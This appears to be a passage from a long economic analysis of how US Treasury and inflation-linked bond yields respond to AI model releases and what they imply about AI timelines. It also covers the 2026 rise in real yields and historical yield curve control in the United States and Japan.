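where Δg is the change in expected annual growth, Δδ is the change in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, and Δσ² is the change in uncertainty about growth. The number of years after year 10 is n. Changes in g or δ shift all the forward rates equally, while a change in uncertainty has a larger effect on more distant ones. In the data, forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points whatever the value of n, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. That leaves

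γ × Δg + Δδ ≈ −0.098

If only growth expectations changed and γ is 2, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If only δ, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, changed, each release lowered it by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. δ covers both because a bond would be worthless in either case.

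Comparing two kinds of bonds suggests that δ can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that mature on the same day would both become worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But at maturities of nine years or more, ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

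The totals are hard to believe. Multiplying the figures by 30 gives a 1.47-point fall in expected growth or a 2.93-point fall in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The first would remove most of the 2 percent growth that people might normally expect. The second would require the probability to have been at least 2.93 percent in late 2022, when the 30-year real yield was only 1.6 percent. Multiplying by 30 also counts some falls more than once, because the windows overlap. But even the figures for a single release are large, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

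### Treasuries as a bet on tax revenue

Investors demand a higher yield on Treasury bonds because the government might repay its debt in dollars that inflation has eroded. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes the debt safer because economic growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending.

They start with estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. If annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Spending would fall so little because health spending depends mainly on the number of old people, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages. The deficit would grow by $388 billion, less than the $529 billion difference between those figures, probably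 because slower growth also lowers the interest rate on the debt.

Faster growth has the opposite effect. Before interest payments, the government's expected deficits over the next thirty years have a present value of $12.5 trillion. The debt has a market value of $32.1 trillion, so investors must be counting on later surpluses worth $44.6 trillion today. An extra 0.1 points of annual growth would cut the thirty-year shortfall to $11.2 trillion and leave the value of the later surpluses roughly unchanged, raising the debt's value by $1.3 trillion, or 4 percent. Kung and colleagues estimate that ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in, though they also give a figure of 101 basis points in the same post.

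This calculation already includes the rise in real interest rates that the standard formula predicts from growth. If rates stayed fixed, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so higher rates cancel about half of it.

Under this explanation, the same fall in yields reflects good news about growth. In the sample of 17 releases that Kung and colleagues discuss, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. If a 0.1-point rise in expected annual growth lowers yields by 70 to 101 basis points, each release raised expected growth by about 0.01 points a year, and all 17 together raised it by 0.15 to 0.22 points. A gain of that size is much easier to believe than a loss of 1.47 points.

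But the yield then depends on both the size of AI's gains and how much of them the government keeps. If investors expect Congress to give back half of the extra revenue in tax cuts, a 9-point fall implies twice as much growth as it would if the government kept all of it. This is a realistic concern, because tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. A credible plan to tax AI companies more heavily could also lower yields without any news about the technology. The government's power to tax already gives it something like a share in the AI industry, and on this account Treasury yields measure the value of that share.

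The size of the share is uncertain. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports an estimate by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve that AI could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, with more than half of the saving in doubt. In the harshest of several outcomes modeled by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, AI permanently displaces workers and almost all the income shifts to owners of capital. Even then, according to Columbia Gorge News, federal debt would be about 126 percent of GDP in 2056, compared with 175 percent in the CBO's baseline. So the government might benefit even if most workers did not.

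The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a healthier budget lowers yields. A Treasury pays a fixed sum, so its owner gains from extra tax revenue only if the risk of inflation or default falls, or if other investors will pay more for the bond's safety. Someone who already regards Treasuries as perfectly safe has nothing to gain. In a presentation, Lustig (2026) acknowledges that investors and policymakers "use competing models of U.S. government debt".

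Market evidence on this explanation is mixed. Kung and colleagues estimate that in a 101-basis-point fall in ordinary Treasury yields, 39 points would come from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher value placed on Treasuries as safe, convenient assets. TIPS already protect against inflation, so their yields should fall only about 60 percent as much. Around the releases of closed models in Björkegren's sample, 30-year TIPS yields fell by 7 to 10 basis points and ordinary yields by 13 to 18, close to that ratio. The bond manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premia. That also fits, but anything that increased demand for safe bonds would lower term premia.

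Andrews and Farboodi are more sceptical, because the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. This is weak evidence against the theory, since default makes no separate contribution to the 101 points. Corporate bonds are a better test. If Treasuries became safer or more desirable, the spread between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened. It narrowed slightly around the 17 releases and widened around the other 13. But AI may also have made some corporate borrowers safer, which would hide the effect.

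### Who saves the gains

Two other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises, and both depend on who receives the gains. In Maresca's 2026 model, worried workers save in safe bonds, which lowers yields, but by too little to explain the observed fall. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the effect on yields is small even if companies adopt AI very quickly. If the whole transition barely lowers yields, news that makes it slightly more likely shouldn't lower them by ten basis points.

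Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, focuses on the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If AI shifts income towards them, total saving eventually rises and real interest rates fall. But during the transition, companies compete for money to build data centres and other capital, which pushes rates up. News that makes this investment boom more likely should therefore raise real yields for the next few years and lower them for the distant future. Around the 17 releases, TIPS yields fell at every maturity, and fell most at the short end. This fits poorly with the rise in rates Caballero predicts during the transition, although the shortest TIPS yield in the data is for two years and expectations about the Federal Reserve strongly affect it.

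### Opposite effects for open and closed models

Björkegren's main finding is harder to explain by growth alone. His sample contains 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Of these, 24 were closed models, which companies kept on their own computers, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone could download and run. Over the 15 days before and after release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

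Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both types of release, so a change in when people expect AI to arrive can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. The study also found no meaningful difference in yields by the model's quality, its distance from the best model available or, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese.

One possible explanation is who receives the gains. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies whose owners save much of the money, while an open model may lead many firms to borrow and invest in their own systems. Kung and colleagues' theory explains this less well, because growth from open models would also raise tax revenue. The theory could fit only if investors expected open models to produce less growth, or growth that was harder to tax.

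The rise around open releases may also be a coincidence. Its statistical significance is borderline, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Meta released its open model Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, a week after Anthropic released the closed Claude 2, so their 31-day windows share 26 days. With so much overlap, the estimates for individual pairs depend on only a few days of trading. The difference between open and closed models is more robust than either effect alone, but it comes from less than three years of data.

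### Data that would separate the explanations

The competing theories disagree about growth and about what else should change when yields fall.

| Explanation | Expected growth | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula (Andrews and Farboodi) | Falls, unless only extreme risks changed | Real yields fall by similar amounts in other rich countries |
| Safer government debt (Kung and colleagues) | Rises | Yields fall most where the government expects the most tax revenue from AI |
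| Worried workers (Maresca) | Rises | Workers save more and buy safe bonds |
| Wealthy savers (Caballero) | Rises | Real yields rise at first and fall only in the long run |

Surveys of professional forecasters would be the most direct check on growth expectations. A change of 0.049 points after one release would be too small to see in them, but a total fall of 1.47 points would be obvious. If long-run growth forecasts have risen or stayed the same since 2022, the pessimistic version of the standard formula is probably wrong, unless bond investors disagree sharply with the forecasters.

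Foreign bonds would help isolate the effect of taxes. A boom or a catastrophe would probably affect Britain and Germany as well as the United States, but the American government would collect more of the tax on American AI companies. The tax explanation would look weak if inflation-linked yields fell equally in all three countries, and much stronger if they fell mainly in the United States. Yields could also fall more there, however, because investors everywhere buy Treasuries when they want safety.

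Changes in tax law would make an even better test. Under Kung and colleagues' theory, later releases should lower yields less if Congress committed to returning the revenue from AI to taxpayers, and more if it introduced a large new tax on AI profits and used the money to reduce the debt. Neither change would alter what a new model could do, so a difference in how yields responded would show how much of the signal came from the government's finances.

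## The rise in long-term real yields in 2026

Long-term real yields rose over 2026 as a whole, although they tended to fall around AI releases. Ordinary Treasury yields reached their highest level in 24 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that low real rates meant investors did not expect transformative AI soon. If they were right, higher rates may mean that investors are changing their minds. But AI companies and governments also borrowed heavily in 2026, and investors came to expect tighter monetary policy, both of which could also have raised yields.

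### How far yields rose

The US 30-year real yield rose from 2.75 percent in March to about 3 percent in mid-August, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). By 3 December it was 3.31 percent (the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, 2026, *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落*). Ordinary yields peaked in early October (MarketWatch, 2026, *The bond market now has an even bigger fear*) and were still high on 15 October, when Yardeni (2026) published *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*.

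The table also includes August figures from Cox, Conlon and Leask's *Treasury yields rebound, wiping out the decline following Bessent’s intervention* (2026) and early November figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026). The last column is the forward rate for years 11 to 30, calculated from the ten-year and 30-year yields.

| Date in 2026 | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | Forward rate, years 11 to 30 |
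|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | 4.20% | 4.70% | 5.24% | 5.51% |
| 15 October | 4.77% | 5.10% | 5.43% | 5.60% |
| 3 November | – | 4.95% | 5.32% | 5.51% |
| 3 December | 4.86% | 5.07% | 5.42% | 5.59% |

Between 20 August and 3 December the two-year yield rose by 66 basis points, but the forward rate for years 11 to 30 rose by only 8. Most of the rise since August is therefore in rates for the next few years, while the interest-rate proposal mainly concerns later decades. On 4 December the ten-year yield fell by another 7 basis points after a weak jobs report, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026).

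Higher expected inflation does not explain these yields. On 3 December the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields was about 2.1 percentage points at maturities of two, ten and thirty years. Chinn (2026) also found in *Is It Real?* that real yields accounted for most of the rise in the ten-year yield between late February and late September.

### Four explanations

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

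| Explanation | Forward rates beyond ten years | Expected inflation | Other rich countries | Days of AI news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth from AI | Rise | Steady or lower | Yields rise too | Yields rise on good news and fall on bad |
| Borrowing by AI companies | Rise | Steady | Yields rise, but less | Yields rise with spending plans and fall when lenders pull back |
| Government deficits | Rise most | Higher, if investors expect inflation to erode the debt | Yields rise most where deficits are largest | Little change, or a fall on good news if AI raises tax revenue |
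| Tighter monetary policy | Little change | Steady or lower | Depends on each central bank | Little change, unless the news alters what the central bank will do |

Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank favours the first explanation. He told Reuters that investors might be anticipating slightly better productivity growth from AI investment (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). A Reuters columnist made a similar case and quoted Barclays, which expects rising productivity and heavy investment to push up real rates.

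Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, agrees in part. American incomes and spending were growing by about 7 percent a year in dollar terms, so a bond paying 5 percent was not especially attractive. Klein also thinks capital has become scarcer relative to good investments, but he traces this to pandemic spending, rearmament and new energy infrastructure as well as data centres. He sees no sign yet that productivity growth is accelerating as it did from 1997 to 2004.

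Foreign yields fit the growth explanation, since British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade in August while expected inflation was broadly steady. Evidence from days of AI news counts against it, because the real forward rate for years six to ten tended to fall on 43 such days since January 2023, according to a PIMCO analysis in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows around 26 model release dates, which leave less room for unrelated news than Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows, and still found that ten-year TIPS yields fell by almost a full percentage point in total. Their data end in September 2025, however, so they can't rule out that investors changed their view of AI in 2026. If that happened, investors were probably reacting more to spending plans and earnings than to new models.

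Borrowing by AI companies could raise yields even if nobody expected faster growth, because investors demand a higher term premium when they have to hold more long-term debt. By mid-August the largest technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had sold almost $220 billion of bonds, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The Dallas Fed points out that loans to AI companies can have the same effect as bonds when the companies swap a floating interest rate for a fixed one, because someone else then takes on the risk that rates will rise.

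Borrowing by AI companies may not have been the main cause. The US government's deficit for the year was about $1.9 trillion, far more than these companies borrowed. PIMCO (2026) found that the average maturity risk of widely held bond indices was well below its post-pandemic peak, so most of the pressure from AI borrowing may still be to come. Any rise in yields that this borrowing did cause reflects the ambitions of a few companies rather than savers' expectations about their own future wealth. State support would make yields still harder to interpret. If a government guaranteed loans for data centres, companies could borrow more and push up Treasury yields without anyone changing their AI timeline.

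The economist Robin Brooks blames the rise on government deficits. He notes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that corporate borrowing relative to saving is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is high by historical standards. The US deficit was about 6 percent of GDP, France's 5 percent and Britain's 4 percent.

Earlier evidence gives this explanation modest support. Christensen and Rudebusch found that ordinary ten-year yields rose by 65 basis points in total around 52 pieces of budget news between 2020 and September 2025. The rise was about 3 basis points for each percentage point added to projected debt as a share of GDP, although the effect was not statistically significant. The real short-term rate that investors expect in the long run rose much less around the same news, so deficits may raise yields mainly through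 the term premium. Investors don't seem to fear that the government will inflate away its debt, since in December they expected inflation of only about 2.1 percent.

The case that monetary policy drove the rise is strongest for the period since August, when two-year yields rose most. Expected interest rates also accounted for most of the rise up to late May by PIMCO's estimate, which attributed only 13 basis points to the term premium. PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui concluded that the rise "isn't really about AI", according to GlobeSt (2026). By early December traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates at least three times by the end of 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

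This explanation overlaps with the first two, because building data centres adds to demand, and strong demand gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Monetary policy also can't easily explain why the forward rate for years 11 to 30 had already reached 5.5 percent in August. Some other cause may have been pushing real rates up for years. Christensen and Rudebusch could not trace most of the longer rise in real rates to news about the budget, AI or the Fed. They suggest looking for global causes, such as rising geopolitical tension and weaker trade and financial links between countries.

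### Whether yields fell when AI shares did

AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in early November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 5.5 percent on 5 November. Brooks used the episode to test the competing explanations, reasoning that if the AI boom had pushed up long yields, those yields should fall along with AI shares.

Shorter yields fell, including the ten-year yield, which dropped from 4.95 percent on 3 November to 4.84 percent later that week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). But the rate for ten-year lending that starts in ten years did not fall, and Brooks concluded that deficits were keeping it high.

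Brooks also considered the 6 November jobs report, which showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. He thinks it would have risen less if investors believed that American growth depended heavily on AI. This is very weak evidence about AI timelines, because it rests on a small movement on a single day and concerns growth over only the next two years.

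The main test has a more serious weakness. Brooks himself links the fall in AI shares to fears of tighter regulation and slower permits for data centres. Such news could reduce companies' profits, and perhaps delay transformative AI by a year or two, without making investors doubt that it will arrive. Distant forward rates barely respond to a delay of that length. In the earlier illustration, with a 20 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in year 10, the forward rate for years 11 to 20 is 5.1 percent. Postponing the jump by two years lowers that rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while halving the probability of the jump lowers it by 1.1 points. With a 5 percent chance of the jump, a two-year delay lowers the rate by 0.02 points, too little to detect in a week of trading.

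Other news that week could also have kept long yields high. The Treasury decided not to cut its sales of long bonds immediately, which disappointed some investors. The election may also have changed what investors expected from the budget. If the value of Treasuries depends partly on expected tax revenue from AI, as Kung and colleagues argue, bad news for AI companies would itself push long yields up.

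An earlier fall in AI shares produced a different result. In mid-October, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and the debt of large data-centre projects also lost value. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 10, despite two reports of higher inflation than economists had expected. Yardeni thinks investors had become less confident about growth. The forward rate for years 11 to 30 also fell by about 10 basis points, so by Brooks's reasoning AI had been raising distant yields. But the news was about financing, so yields may have fallen because investors expected AI companies to borrow less. MarketWatch attributed much of October's fall in yields to investors selling shares in a panic and buying Treasuries for safety.

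Over the rest of November, real yields rose even though investors remained worried about AI shares. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) that a global index of inflation-linked bonds had lost 1.91 percent that month, against 0.43 percent for ordinary government bonds. The gap was the largest in any month since December 2022. Expected US inflation over ten years fell from 2.36 to 2.15 percent, and the ten-year real yield rose by roughly a third of a percentage point between early November and 3 December.

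Optimism about AI is unlikely to have caused that rise. Monetary policy is a better explanation, because in a single week traders raised the odds of two Fed rate increases by the end of January from 11 to nearly 70 percent. TIPS are also harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries, so nervous investors may have demanded a higher yield to hold them. Brooks is probably right that hopes for AI did not keep yields high in November, but his test does not show that deficits were responsible.

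### The Treasury's purchases of long bonds

The US government also tried to lower long yields. On 18 August the 30-year yield reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2007. The next day the Treasury announced larger buybacks, in which it repurchases its own bonds before they mature. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks* (2026), the maximum for each purchase of bonds maturing in 10 to 30 years would rise from $2 billion to at least $4 billion between 9 September and 4 November. The 30-year yield fell to as low as 5.187 percent on the day of the announcement, as Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns reported in *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (2026).

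The purchases were small relative to the market. The previous schedule allowed for up to $14 billion in total (Business Standard, 2026), so doubling it added another $14 billion or somewhat more. The Treasury planned to sell $25 billion of 30-year bonds in one auction that August (U.S. Treasury, 2026), and the whole market was worth about $32 trillion. The buybacks also did not reduce the debt, because the Treasury would pay for them by selling short-term bills or drawing on its account at the Fed.

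By 20 August, yields had returned to about their level before the announcement. A forecaster who mistook the initial ten-basis-point fall for news about AI would have lowered the probability of transformative AI within thirty years by up to three percentage points, and raised it again a day later. Maia Crook of JPMorgan Chase warned that the intervention might raise yields in the long run, because investors could demand compensation for a less predictable Treasury.

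The threat of further intervention may matter more than the purchases. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI argued that investors would now hesitate to bet heavily against long bonds "for fear of being ambushed again" (Cox 2026, *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market*). Chow and colleagues rely on those bets to raise yields when the market underestimates AI. A trader who expects AI to raise yields now also has to predict what the Treasury will do. The economist Mohamed El-Erian also called the purchases small, but saw them as part of a broader move towards yield curve control, a policy of holding government bond yields at a chosen level.

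### What the rise implies for AI timelines

The 30-year real yield is now above the 2.8 percent that Chow and colleagues' model predicts without AI, so the conversion rule no longer gives a negative probability. But the probability depends almost entirely on the assumed yield without AI.

| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Chance of transformative AI within 30 years implied by a yield of 3.31% |
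|---|---|
| 3.3% | About 0 |
| 2.8%, the model's prediction | 14% |
| 1.6%, the yield at the end of 2022 | 40% |
| 1.0% | 50% |

The 40 percent figure is probably too high, because it assumes that deficits, corporate borrowing and monetary policy have added nothing to yields since 2022. But even the 14 percent figure can be explained without anyone expecting transformative AI. With log utility, an extra half a percentage point of growth every year would raise the yield by about as much as a 14 percent chance of a boom or extinction. Manoukian and Barclays describe something much closer to that extra growth than to a boom or extinction, and Klein doesn't yet see even the extra growth in the productivity data.

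The yield is still more informative about short timelines. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within about ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the real yield, so it would fit a yield of 3.3 percent only if the real yield without AI were about −3 percent. In *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, Kirchner guesses that Halperin would consider the rise too small for AI that transforms economic growth, but adds that it could reflect reasonable doubts about how fast AI will spread. The guess fits what Halperin said in March, and the yield has since risen by only about half a percentage point.

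The rise in long-term real yields makes them weaker evidence against transformative AI within thirty years than they were in 2023, but it is poor evidence that investors now expect transformative AI in that time. The evidence would be much stronger if forward rates for years 11 to 30 rose in several rich countries, mostly on days of good AI news.

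## Bond markets where the central bank set the yield

El-Erian saw the Treasury's 2026 buybacks as a move towards yield curve control. The Federal Reserve held down Treasury yields this way from 1942 to 1951, and the Bank of Japan did the same with its government's ten-year yield from 2016 to 2024. While a central bank holds a yield firmly in place, nobody can infer expectations of growth or extinction from it. Purchases of a fixed size hide less information, because economists can estimate how much they shift the yield. In both countries, people could still get some of the lost information from related markets that the central bank did not control.

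### The American ceiling, 1942 to 1951

When the United States entered the Second World War, the Treasury had to borrow enormous sums and did not want investors to wait for higher rates. In March 1942 the Fed agreed to keep yields in a fixed pattern, from ⅜ percent on short-term bills to 2.5 percent on the longest bonds. Garbade (2020), in *Managing the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s*, explains that the Fed then had to buy whatever private investors did not want at those yields. Its holdings of Treasury securities grew from $2.25 billion at the end of 1941 to $24.26 billion four years later.

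The Fed pegged the bill rate by standing ready to buy any amount at ⅜ percent. For bonds, it set only a ceiling on yields, which it never formally announced, but some investors worked it out within weeks. *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951* (2021) reports that by May 1942 a leading financial weekly was telling readers to stop worrying about the direction of interest rates and think about which maturities to own. Brunnermeier and colleagues' model predicts that investors will behave this way under heavy intervention, studying the government instead of the asset.

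Because the ceiling on yields kept bond prices from falling much, bonds were almost as safe as bills and paid two percentage points more, so investors moved from bills into bonds. By late 1945 the Fed held 75 percent of all bills but less than 1 percent of bonds, and long yields had dropped to 2.33 percent. Chaurushiya and Kuttner (2003) argue in *Targeting the Yield Curve*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, that the low bill rate did more than the ceiling to hold down long yields. A long yield is roughly the average of the short rates that investors expect, plus a term premium. If they expect the bill rate to stay at ⅜ percent indefinitely, the long yield will be low whatever they think about growth. A long yield can therefore reflect policy more than the economy even when it is well below its ceiling and the central bank is not buying bonds to defend that ceiling.

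Prices rose quickly once the government relaxed its wartime controls. Garbade puts consumer price inflation at 8.5 percent in 1946, 14.5 percent in 1947 and 7.75 percent in 1948. The long yield was 2.22 percent in June 1947 and 2.45 percent in January 1948. Federal Reserve History's *The Treasury-Fed Accord* gives inflation of 17.6 percent for the twelve months to June 1947, so a bond yielding a little over 2 percent lost about 13 percent of its purchasing power in a year.

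This doesn't prove that the policy hid what investors expected, because they may have thought that inflation would soon pass or that the Fed would stop it. The Korean War provides better evidence. In early 1950, 15 percent of people surveyed by the Michigan Survey Research Center expected consumer prices to rise. A year later 76 percent did, and prices were rising at an annual rate of 17.2 percent. Yet in March 1951 the long yield was only 2.47 percent. The survey wasn't specific to bond investors, but they can hardly have missed the inflation that so many other people had noticed.

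A ceiling can also reverse the signal that AI forecasters look for in real yields. Suppose news of a coming boom makes people spend more while the central bank holds nominal yields down. The extra spending then pushes up prices instead of nominal yields. Expected inflation rises, so the real yield falls when, under the standard formula, it should rise.

Some of the information missing from the yield could be found in how much the Fed had to buy. In July 1947 it stopped pegging the bill rate, which reached 0.95 percent by the end of the year, and bonds lost much of their advantage. By December 1948 the Fed's bond holdings had grown from less than $1 billion to about $11 billion. The long yield had risen by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the purchases were a much better guide than the yield to how many investors wanted to sell, though not to their reasons. Investors may have feared inflation,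 doubted that the ceiling would last or preferred bills now that they paid more.

Interest rates on private debt also moved a little. In 1946 the rate on bankers' acceptances, which are short-term debts guaranteed by a bank, rose from just under ½ to ¾ percent while Treasury bills stayed at ⅜. The spread on top-rated corporate bonds widened from 30 to 47 basis points between July and December 1947, as the Fed began to defend the ceiling. But the spread barely narrowed after the pressure had gone, so Chaurushiya and Kuttner doubt that the ceiling explains much of the widening.

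The Korean War ended the policy. President Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, wanted to keep the ceiling, which protected the value of war bonds and made borrowing cheap. The Fed was creating money to buy bonds, which added to the inflation it wanted to stop. On 3 March 1951 the two sides announced the Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord, which ended the Fed's commitment to the ceiling. The long yield passed 2.5 percent in April, and the Treasury offered to exchange bondholders' bonds for ones paying 2.75 percent to cover part of their losses.

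### Japan's ten-year target, 2016 to 2024

The Bank of Japan adopted yield curve control after more than three years of huge bond purchases had failed to bring inflation up to its 2 percent target. It set the overnight rate at −0.1 percent and aimed to keep the ten-year yield near zero, within a band that it widened five times. The dates in the table are from Shiratsuka (2024), in *What Did the Yield Curve Control Policy Do?*

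| Date | Upper limit on the ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 0.1% |
| July 2018 | 0.2% |
| March 2021 | 0.25% |
| December 2022 | 0.5% |
| July 2023 | 1.0% |
| October 2023 | 1.0%, no longer a strict limit |
| March 2024 | Policy ended |

If the yield approached the limit, the Bank bought more bonds than it had scheduled, and if that failed, it offered to buy unlimited amounts at a fixed price. While investors believed the Bank would keep to the limit, it could buy less. Its purchases fell from about 90 percent of newly issued bonds before the policy to about 60 percent in 2019. In 2022, as interest rates rose abroad, investors bet heavily that the Bank would have to raise or abandon the limit, and it bought huge amounts of bonds to defend it.

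Fujita (2023) reported in *What is happening in Japan's bond market?* that by January 2023 the Bank of Japan owned more than half of Japan's government bond market and 97 percent of one ten-year issue. The head of bond trading at Barclays in Japan said that his team checked the Bank's announcement just after ten each morning, and that the announcement determined how the market moved that day. In October 2022 the benchmark ten-year bond went four sessions without a trade for the first time since 1999, according to the newspaper Business Recorder. When it traded again, the yield was 0.245 percent, just under the Bank's limit of 0.25 percent.

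### What nearby markets revealed

Interest-rate swaps were the most useful substitute for bond yields. In the kind that Shiratsuka studied, one side pays a fixed rate for, say, ten years and the other pays whatever the overnight rate turns out to be. The fixed rate depends on where traders expect short rates to go, and the Bank of Japan did not intervene directly in this market. Swap rates and bond yields normally moved together, but in January 2023 the ten-year swap rate passed 1 percent while the Bank capped the bond yield at 0.5 percent. *Yield Curve Control* (2019) found that the Bank's unlimited bond purchases pulled yields back into the band but did not always affect swap rates immediately.

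In the same month, the eight-year bond yielded 0.62 percent, more than the ten-year, and the fifteen-year yielded 1.15 percent. Shiratsuka fitted a smooth curve through the yields at every maturity except ten years and calculated the ten-year yield implied by that curve. The actual yield was up to 30 basis points lower. This probably understates the distortion, because the Bank's purchases also lowered yields at nearby maturities. The largest gap between the ten-year swap rate and the bond yield was about 50 basis points.

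The yen also responded. In September 2022 it weakened past 145 to the dollar for the first time since 1998 (BNN Bloomberg, 2022), and by mid-January 2023 it had recovered to a seven-month high as traders came to expect a change of policy. But the yen-dollar rate depends on American interest rates as much as Japanese ones, so it is very hard to convert into a bond yield.

On 20 December 2022, the Bank unexpectedly raised the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, citing the poor functioning of the bond market, according to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Debt Management Report 2023* (2023). The ten-year yield jumped from 0.250 to 0.447 percent (S&P Global, 2022), which showed that the limit had been holding it down, as the swaps and the neighbouring bonds had suggested.

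But the swap rates largely reflected what traders expected the Bank to do. Much of the pressure on them came from foreign investors betting that it would abandon the limit. If traders had been certain that the Bank would keep overnight rates near zero for ten years, the ten-year swap rate would have stayed near zero, and neither market would have shown expectations of a boom. For AI forecasts, foreign bonds may be a better substitute, since British and German real yields could still rise if the United States capped its own yields.

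Limiting the yield on one maturity also distorts forward rates. In October 2022, the ten-year yield was 0.245 percent and the twenty-year yield was 1.07 percent, so the forward rate for years 11 to 20 was about 1.9 percent. If the Bank was holding the ten-year yield 30 basis points too low and the twenty-year yield was accurate, the true forward rate was 1.6 percent. An observer could easily have mistaken the extra 0.3 percentage points for optimism about the distant future. Shiratsuka found the same bias in estimates of Japan's long-run forward rate and calls that rate "a very distorted indicator".

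### Bond purchases without a target

A central bank can instead announce how many bonds it will buy and let the yield adjust. Like a subsidy of known size, this distorts the level of the yield but barely affects how the yield responds to news, as long as the pace of buying doesn't change.

The Bank of Japan estimated that its policies had lowered long-term rates by about one percentage point since 2016, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). That estimate includes the effect of the yield target, so the bond purchases alone probably lowered rates by less. Under the conversion rule, purchases that lowered the 30-year real yield by one percentage point would hide a 26 percent chance of transformative AI. An observer can add that percentage point back to the yield, but any error in the estimate carries over into the forecast. The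 bank also warned in its review that the effects of such policies are less certain than those of conventional monetary policy.

The correction is still needed after a yield limit ends. Shiratsuka found that swap rates stayed well above bond yields after October 2023, which suggests that the Bank of Japan's continued buying was holding yields down. In September 2024 the Bank owned 569 trillion yen of government bonds, still more than half the total, according to Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024).

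Purchases can also change what investors believe about the economy. *Unconventional Monetary Policy and U.S. Firm Stock Prices* (Rogers, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that American share prices fell when the Fed's bond-buying announcements were more generous than markets had expected, apparently because investors concluded that the Fed had become more pessimistic. Correcting only for the direct effect of the purchases on yields would miss this change in beliefs.

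### Effects on share prices

Bond purchases may also make share prices less informative. *Learning from Interest Rates* (Breugem, Buss and Peress, 2020) measured price informativeness for large American companies outside finance, meaning how well each year's share prices predicted which companies would earn more five years later. Prices were more informative in years when real interest rates were higher. An increase in the Fed's holdings of mortgage bonds from 0.5 to 6 percent of GDP was associated with a fall of more than 35 percent in price informativeness.

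In one theory, a share price can rise because investors have learned good news about profits or because fewer shares are for sale. The interest rate helps investors tell these causes apart, but it is less reliable when it is low.

The evidence that Fed purchases had an effect is limited. The Fed began buying mortgage bonds only in 2009 and the share prices in the main analysis end in 2012, so the result depends on about four years soon after a severe financial crisis. Prices may have predicted earnings badly in those years for other reasons. Government borrowing had the opposite relationship with price informativeness over five decades of data. A rise in federal debt from 38 to 49 percent of GDP was associated with share prices that were 15 percent more informative.

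Buying shares directly, as official funds in China have also done, probably does more damage. The Bank of Japan bought exchange-traded funds, which hold every company in an index regardless of its prospects. *The Bank of Japan's equity purchases and stock illiquidity* found that as the Bank's stake in a company grew, its shares became harder to trade and their prices reflected information less efficiently. Liquidity fell mainly among small and young companies.

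## Prediction markets on the arrival of advanced AI

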